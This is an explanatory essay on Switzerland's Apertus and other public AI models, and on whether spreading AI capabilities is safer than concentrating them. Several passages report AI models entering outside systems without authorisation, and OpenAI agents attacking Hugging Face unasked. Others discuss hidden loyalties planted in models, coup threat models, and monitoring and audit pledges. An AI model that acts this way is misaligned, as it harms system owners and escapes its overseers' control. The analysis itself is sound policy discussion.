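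Apertus was released on 2 September 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes early users who called the model "unusable". *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that the model reproduced biases found in large commercial systems. Openness does not remove such biases, but it makes their source easier to find.

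Some of the disappointment came from comparing Apertus, which its developers released as a foundation for others to adapt, with ChatGPT, a finished product. But the team's own tests show that Apertus was also weaker than other downloadable models. The table gives percentage scores for the versions that follow instructions. The first three models are fully open, and the last two are open-weight.

| Test | Apertus 70B | EuroLLM 22B (preview) | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
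|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, many languages | 62.7 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| School mathematics | 77.6 | 75.5 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Programming | 73.0 | 75.2 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 72.8 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 were nine to twelve months old when Apertus came out. Apertus did better in some multilingual tests. Before fine-tuning, it had the highest score of all the models tested on a measure of common-sense reasoning in several languages. An engineer at the Swiss company Artificialy told Ibrahim that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

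Version 1.5 of Apertus followed on 24 July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) explains that the team trained the larger existing model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on another 4 trillion. Apertus can now process images and, experimentally, speech. It can also reason before answering and take in four times more text at once than before.

The web agency Liip tested both versions of Apertus in a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich, and compared them with OpenAI's cheaper closed models. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that Liip's software rated 40 percent of answers as good with Apertus 1.0 and 59 percent with 1.5. Over a similar period, the OpenAI version of the chatbot rose from 70 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 87 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. Apertus therefore improved considerably,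 but the gap narrowed only from 30 to 28 percentage points.

This test did not compare the models alone, because each chatbot used different software to find relevant documents. Apertus also received half as much source text per question, because Liip paid about four times as much per token for it as for Luna. In this case the public model works as a guaranteed baseline, but at that price it can hardly put pressure on what OpenAI charges.

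### Who uses Apertus?

By early September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times, and by late October Swissinfo put the figure at over 6 million. One small Llama model had 6 million downloads in a single month in 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never run it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Ibrahim there were at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred modified versions.

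The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino is probably the best example of a good fit. Its officials translate confidential documents between languages including Italian, German, Romanian and Ukrainian. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton's computer centre has installed a translation tool based on Apertus on its own systems, so the documents stay inside the administration. In Basel, journalists at the news site Bajour use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves (CSCS, 2026).

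Other users are more hesitant. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks that need several independent steps, such as comparing and booking flights. Liip had not used it in any client project by September 2026.

### OLMo and EuroLLM

The closest American counterpart to Apertus is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for Ai2 to build open models for scientific research. Nvidia, which sells the necessary chips, is providing slightly more than half, $77 million, and NSF is providing $75 million. Ai2 released OLMo 2 before the announcement, so that model's results are weak evidence of what the public money has achieved.

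OLMo 2 had fewer than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model but scored higher on tests of English general knowledge and mathematics. Apertus scored slightly higher on the multilingual version of the knowledge test, where its wider range of languages helped. A government that mainly needs English has less reason to pay for a model like Apertus.

Universities and companies from several European countries trained EuroLLM on a public supercomputer in Spain to handle all the EU's official languages. Its 22-billion-parameter preview has less than a third as many parameters as Apertus, but scored within six points of it on every test in the table and slightly higher in programming. This suggests that Europe's public developers are duplicating some of one another's work. Their priorities differ, though, since Apertus covers many more languages and has stricter data rules.

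### What researchers learned from open data

The Apertus team tested the Goldfish method by adding selected texts to the training data a known number of times, then checking whether the model could recite them. The model largely could not recite them, even after 128 exposures. The team also published cases where the method failed. Outsiders cannot run the same check on Kimi because they do not know which texts Moonshot used or how often each appeared.

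Fan and colleagues tested whether respecting websites' wishes makes a model worse in a 2025 study that is part of the research around Apertus. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without data from sites that had opted out of crawling. Leaving these sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge but harmed performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where major publishers block crawlers. The strict data rules therefore probably explain only part of Apertus' weakness. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point to another cause of its weakness in mathematics and programming, where most competing models had received extra reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

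Ai2 has used its open data to build OLMoTrace, a tool that searches OLMo's training text for passages that match the model's answers. A user who doubts an answer can look for a possible source, although a match doesn't prove that the model relied on that passage. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one basis for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building clinical models. Because the framework is fully open, auditors can search the training data for questions from medical exams.

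Staying fully open takes continuing work. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reviews the training data summaries that EU law requires. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026) gave the summary for the first version of Apertus an A for transparency, but AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary for version 1.5 only a C.

### Why a published model still needs money

Tan and colleagues argue that a model's weights alone are "inert" for most people. Somebody has to run the model on expensive chips, connect it to other software and keep improving it. Research funders often pay for training but seldom for this later work.

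The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that Tan helps to run, hosts Apertus for people outside Switzerland. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that the service set aside over 115,000 chip-hours for the model's first month, spread over 20 clusters in at least five countries. That equals about 160 chips running day and night, and would cost around $230,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A year at that capacity would take almost a quarter as much chip time as Apertus's main training run.

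Public AI relied on partners for these machines. It listed Amazon Web Services first, and the others included public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. A public model can therefore depend on one of the companies it is supposed to offer an alternative to. The dependence is weaker than with a closed model, because Public AI can move the weights to another host if Amazon withdraws. CSCS now also runs Apertus 1.5 for Swiss academics, and Swisscom sells access to businesses.

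Even a well-hosted model is only one part of a useful product. Liip's chatbot, for example, gave an outdated figure for Zurich's population partly because its search software ranked old statistical documents above current ones. Commercial developers can also learn from millions of conversations, while an open model's users are scattered among hosts that rarely share what they learn. The Apertus team is trying to learn more from users with help from Proton, a Swiss company known for private email. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton will pass on feedback that users of its chatbot volunteer.

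Current AI, a partnership founded at a 2025 summit in Paris, wants to provide the missing layers. It built an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat on top of Apertus in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Alpha Chat shows users how much time and energy they have spent, lets them delete all their data with one click, and avoids presenting itself as a person. This shows that a small group can quickly turn a public model into a working product, but it doesn't show that many people will prefer that product to ChatGPT.

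Much of the funding for these projects is temporary. The ETH Domain's CHF 20 million is for 2025 to 2028, and Ai2's award lasts five years. Current AI is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years, and Public AI depends on its partners' continued generosity. The Apertus team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027, but a canton that builds its translation service on Apertus may need new versions well after 2028. These projects could end as BLOOM did. Its developers trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022, when it was one of the largest open models, but they did not produce a successor of similar size before the project ended.

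### Should governments adapt existing models instead?

A government could avoid most of the cost of training a model by fine-tuning one that someone else has published. Singapore's SEA-LION project does this for Southeast Asian languages, using models from several developers. If Ticino had wanted only a private translation service, adapting a stronger open-weight model might have been cheaper than helping pay for a new one.

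SEA-LION also shows why somebody should train fully open models. Its developers based one version on Apertus because they wanted to know exactly what data the model had learned from. Fine-tuning a model doesn't reveal what it was trained on or guarantee that its original developer will publish the next one. These are good reasons to keep a few fully open models up to date, but not to train a separate one for every country. Most governments would probably get more from adapting a shared model to their own languages and services.

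A public model that only matches the best models of two years ago may be good enough for translating forms or studying how models memorise text, but it is not good enough for difficult programming or for finding software flaws before attackers do. Such a model also gives a government little bargaining power over companies, because their best models have no public equivalent. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says the model is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models.

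Politicians might also steer a public model towards their own views. Tan and colleagues accept that public bodies can be inefficient and open to capture, but point to successes such as GPS and the early internet. The Swiss team published its training methods and the charter it used to shape the model's answers on controversial subjects, so outsiders could notice a change in a later version and keep using the old one. Users of a closed model have less protection. A government could still cut the budget of a team whose model gave unwelcome answers, and the NSF grants terminated in 2025 show that such pressure is possible.

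Chips are another limit on independence. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland must not give in to the Big Tech narrative*, Marcel Salathé, a co-director of EPFL's AI centre, calls models such as Apertus a step forward rather than a breakthrough, because a few powers still dominate computing, chips and data. Switzerland can run the current Apertus without American permission, but would struggle to train a much larger successor if it could not buy American chips.

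### A "CERN for AI"

Several groups have suggested that countries jointly fund a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre near Geneva. CERN's member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. Together they spend about CHF 1.3 billion a year on equipment that few of them could afford alone.

An AI laboratory near the frontier would cost much more. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European one would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is €10 billion to €12 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN spends. The three-year total is slightly more than the headline total for Europe's seven planned gigafactories. The laboratory would also have to replace its chips every few years, whereas physicists can use an accelerator for decades.

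Tan and colleagues prefer an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European countries built together. Each country would have its own organisation, run as a public utility, and the organisations would cooperate on shared models. This would let countries keep control of local services and might be easier to start. But the partners would still have to agree on whose computers to use and which languages to favour, and each government would want jobs and contracts at home.

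CERN's rules on openness would be harder to copy than its budget. Its founding treaty bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory could not safely promise to publish a frontier model's weights until it knew what the model could do. Its members would need to agree in advance on who could stop a release and whether a government that had paid for the model could use it before everyone else.

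## Would spreading AI capabilities make the world safer?

An international laboratory would leave the most capable models with a small group, even if that group answered to several governments. This is reassuring if the greater danger seems to be that one of many holders might use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, which is a reason to restrict it. It is less so if the greater danger seems to be that a few people might use it to take power over everyone else, which is a reason to spread it. Neither has happened, so both cases rest more on argument than on evidence.

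### The danger of too few holders

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to run the government, and both can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of both groups. They are concerned with systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

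Three things would make a coup easier. AI systems that replace soldiers or officials might obey only the head of their institution, so nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into a model during training, and governments might adopt the model without noticing. Finally, a few people could have capabilities that nobody else can match, either because one project gets far ahead or because a small group inside a leading project controls its best models.

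In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson described three routes to power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

Publishing weights would mainly help with exclusive access, but only partly, because open models are further behind the models that companies keep for themselves than behind the models they sell. It would do nothing about an army whose AI systems obey one person. Outsiders could search a published model for hidden loyalties, but if they missed one, publication would help to spread it. Ten ministries running copies of the same compromised model would in practice amount to a single holder.

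A few people can also do great harm without wanting power. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. They did so months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

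Concentration also makes it easier for a government to capture the industry. In June 2026 the US government got two of the best models taken offline by sending one company a letter. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that lets companies volunteer to give the government early access to new models (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Officials can use that access to find dangers before the public does, but they could also ask for favours, and a company that feared another such letter would find it hard to refuse. A government would have much more trouble pressuring fifty developers in twenty countries.

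Amodei accepts that democracies could abuse powerful AI, and in January 2026 he called for "guardrails for everyone", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. But he most fears that an authoritarian state will build stronger models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, he wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. Publishing weaker models would offer little protection against that, so he wants to keep powerful chips out of China. This would concentrate AI in democracies, and people elsewhere would have to trust American companies and whoever governs the United States.

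In *My techno-optimism*, a 2023 essay, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, to make decentralisation safer. He calls this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can mean defensive or decentralised. Examples include air filters, early detection of pandemics, software that its makers can prove secure, and tools that help people judge disputed claims online. He also argues that people who can protect themselves easily have less need of a powerful ruler. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easy to defend and helped its cantons govern themselves.

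This is good advice about what to fund, since an air filter protects people whoever holds the models. It helps less in deciding who should hold a capability that has no good defence yet. Buterin himself doubts that a world of many competing superintelligent systems would stay in balance.

### The danger of too many holders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the opposite worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make, but scientists did not know that before they studied the physics. If the weapons had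 been easy to make, some of the world's billions of people would probably have used them.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in basic ways. At present, states cannot reliably prevent individual crimes, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and people have very different motives. Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world might need extremely effective policing, including constant surveillance, and strong global government. He acknowledges that these could make tyranny easier. Adopting them to prevent devastation would also put in place much of what a plotter in Davidson and colleagues' scenario needs.

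Open weights matter to this argument because they increase the number of people who could misuse a dangerous capability. Suppose that one person in a million would use a catastrophic capability in a given year if they had it. The chance that at least one person uses it that year is about 10 percent if 100,000 people have it, and 63 percent if a million do. A biological attacker also needs materials and practical skill, so far fewer people could carry out an attack than download the model.

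People with good intentions can also release a harmful model. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which affects groups in which any member can take an action with consequences for everyone. Each member decides alone whether the action would do more good than harm. Everybody's estimate is somewhat wrong, and the member with the most optimistic estimate acts. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody wrongly judges a harmful action to be beneficial and takes it.

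For example, suppose that publishing a model would do one unit of net harm, and that developers' estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be beneficial. If three developers can each publish the model, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent, and with ten developers it is 82 percent.

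Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of such a group defer to its collective judgement, for example by voting. If the three developers published only when a majority approved, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 7 percent. But a group can also be too cautious. If every member has a veto, the most pessimistic one can block a release that would have done a lot of good.

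Slowing development is difficult for a similar reason. A single developer that continues can defeat the purpose. If each of six developers has a 90 percent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all six do is 53 percent. With twenty developers, it is 12 percent.

### Is one bad actor enough?

Having more holders raises the risk of a catastrophic release but lowers the risk of an abuse of power. For example, if each of *n* developers independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing something catastrophic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^*n*. If an abuse of power succeeds only when every holder joins, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of joining, the chance that all of them do is 0.1^*n*.

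| Holders | At least one catastrophic release | All join an abuse of power | One or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 1% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | Almost zero | 40.1% |

On these figures, two holders are safest, but nobody knows the real probabilities. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic release, ten holders would be slightly safer than one, with a total risk of 9.6 percent compared with 10.9 percent.

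The assumption that all holders must join matters even more than the percentages. With three holders at 10 percent each, the chance of a successful abuse depends heavily on how many have to take part:

| How many of the three must join | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One | 27.1% |
| Two | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% |

Spreading AI protects people only if the other holders can stop the one who misbehaves. If any holder can carry out an abuse of power alone, going from one holder to three makes such an abuse nearly three times as likely. Rivals with similar models could plausibly expose or resist a plot to take over a country. They are much less likely to be able to stop a pathogen, because it cannot be recalled once released.

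The calculations also assume that holders act independently, but the leading companies do not. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These incidents seem likely to have a common cause because the three companies train and test their models in similar ways, although each company could have been careless separately. Most leading developers also rent computing power from the same few cloud companies and answer to the same government.

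Suppose that one time in five the three holders all make the same choice, perhaps because a government gives them the same order, and otherwise they decide separately. The chance that all three join an abuse of power rises about twentyfold, from 0.1 percent to about 2.1 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophic release falls slightly, from 14.3 to 12.4 percent. Shared influences therefore weaken the case for spreading AI much more than the case for restricting it.

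Competition also links developers, because each may cut corners to keep up with the others. If competition among ten developers raised each one's chance of a catastrophic release from 5 to 8 percent, the chance of at least one such release would rise from 40 to 57 percent.

Chinese developers are more independent of the American companies, which makes a joint abuse of power less likely but also makes it harder to agree on a slowdown.

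### The slowdown pledges and the White House accord

The leading American companies tried to coordinate in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

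Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two required partners.

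Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to give evaluators the same access, in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Lau and colleagues record that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

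Four subscribers to AI services responded with a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law protects customers by making competitors decide separately, which makes it harder for companies to coordinate when safety depends on it.

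On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino, each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

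None of the four layers limits the pace of development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and companies were already taking or had promised some of the steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". On 3 December, officials and the companies set some deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

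*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the accord at length. The wording concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the four layers do not distinguish open models from closed ones. A signatory that publishes a frontier model's weights should therefore apply the four layers, although only the checks before publication can have much effect on open models. Meta published Muse Spark Open about two weeks after signing.

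Many important open-weight developers did not sign, including Amazon, which published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Mistral did not sign either, nor did any Chinese company. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, five weeks after the ceremony.

China seems unlikely to join a slowdown soon. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China, and the Chinese commerce ministry criticised the essay within two days (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that American companies want to maintain their dominance of the market. Global Times has its own reasons to say so, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Amodei proposed slowing a race his company was winning. On 2 December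 Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

American leaders also cite the race as a reason not to stop. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to cooperate much "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

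Having few participants makes an agreement easier to negotiate and compliance easier to check, but does not give the participants a reason to limit themselves. Six companies under one government went from Amodei's essay to a joint document in only 17 days, which would have been much harder with sixty. But they agreed on audits that required little sacrifice, and left out the limits on pace that might have required much more. The United States and China are only two parties, and they have not agreed to limit pace either.

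### Several accountable developers

Many people want something between a single holder and unlimited access. One option is to have enough frontier developers that no one company is in control, but few enough that outsiders can supervise them all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (in which AI takes over building its own successors), and more general pacing of the frontier.

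Such a law would work by making each developer safer. If it halved each company's chance of a catastrophic release, from 5 to 2.5 percent, the chance of at least one such release among three companies would fall from 14.3 to 7.3 percent. Embedded evaluators could also help prevent abuses of power, because they might notice if executives misused an unreleased model, whereas tests before release would come too late.

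But the evaluators would have to be independent. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client. California took a step towards fixing this in September 2026 with laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. If every company used the same evaluator, though, they would all miss the problems it missed.

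Amodei says Anthropic can lead a "race to the top", in which other companies feel pressure to copy its good practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the more basic objection that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and encourages others to do the same, while its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate". Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that companies should stay liable for harm they negligently cause, that liability alone is not enough, and that states should be free to adopt stricter rules than Congress. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

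### A public or multinational project

Sitaraman and Pascal's 2024 paper *The National Security Case for Public AI* argues against relying on a few lightly regulated companies as national champions. It proposes public options for computing and models, and utility-style regulation of the companies. This would make the state less dependent on private decisions, but it would give more power to heads of state and military officials, two of the groups that Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to attempt a coup. Courts and legislatures would need real control over how the government used its models.

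A multinational project could require several governments to approve each major use. If three governments each had a veto and a plotter had an independent 10 percent chance of winning over each one, the chance of winning over all three would be 0.1 percent. The project could also avoid the unilateralist's curse by applying the same rule to publishing weights. But a legal veto would give little protection if all the computers were in one country whose army could seize them. The project would also have to replace national and private efforts at the frontier, because otherwise it would only add another developer.

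In a January 2025 essay, Buterin suggested a technical version of the veto for emergencies, in which chips for large-scale AI would run only if they received signatures from three international bodies every week. Many companies and countries could own the chips, but any of the three bodies could stop all of them at once. This would make it much easier to slow AI development even when many developers could otherwise proceed. It would also give each body enormous power to disrupt the economy, and chipmakers and governments would have to adopt the system before an emergency.

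### Releasing everything except the most hazardous capabilities

The third compromise is to publish most models and withhold only what could help someone cause a catastrophe. Amodei's July proposal for mandatory testing would lead to something like this if models that failed stayed private. This compromise fits the risk, because it restricts only the capabilities that would let a single bad actor cause a catastrophe.

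Selective release is probably more practical in biology than in hacking, and it needs nearly every capable developer to take part, including those in China. Even if they all did, it would do little to prevent a coup. Developers would have most reason to withhold capabilities such as hacking and weapons development, which Davidson and colleagues think could also help a small group seize power. Withholding them from the public leaves them with a few companies and governments. If a company keeps such a model private, outsiders would therefore need to be able to see how its executives, and any officials they share it with, are using it.
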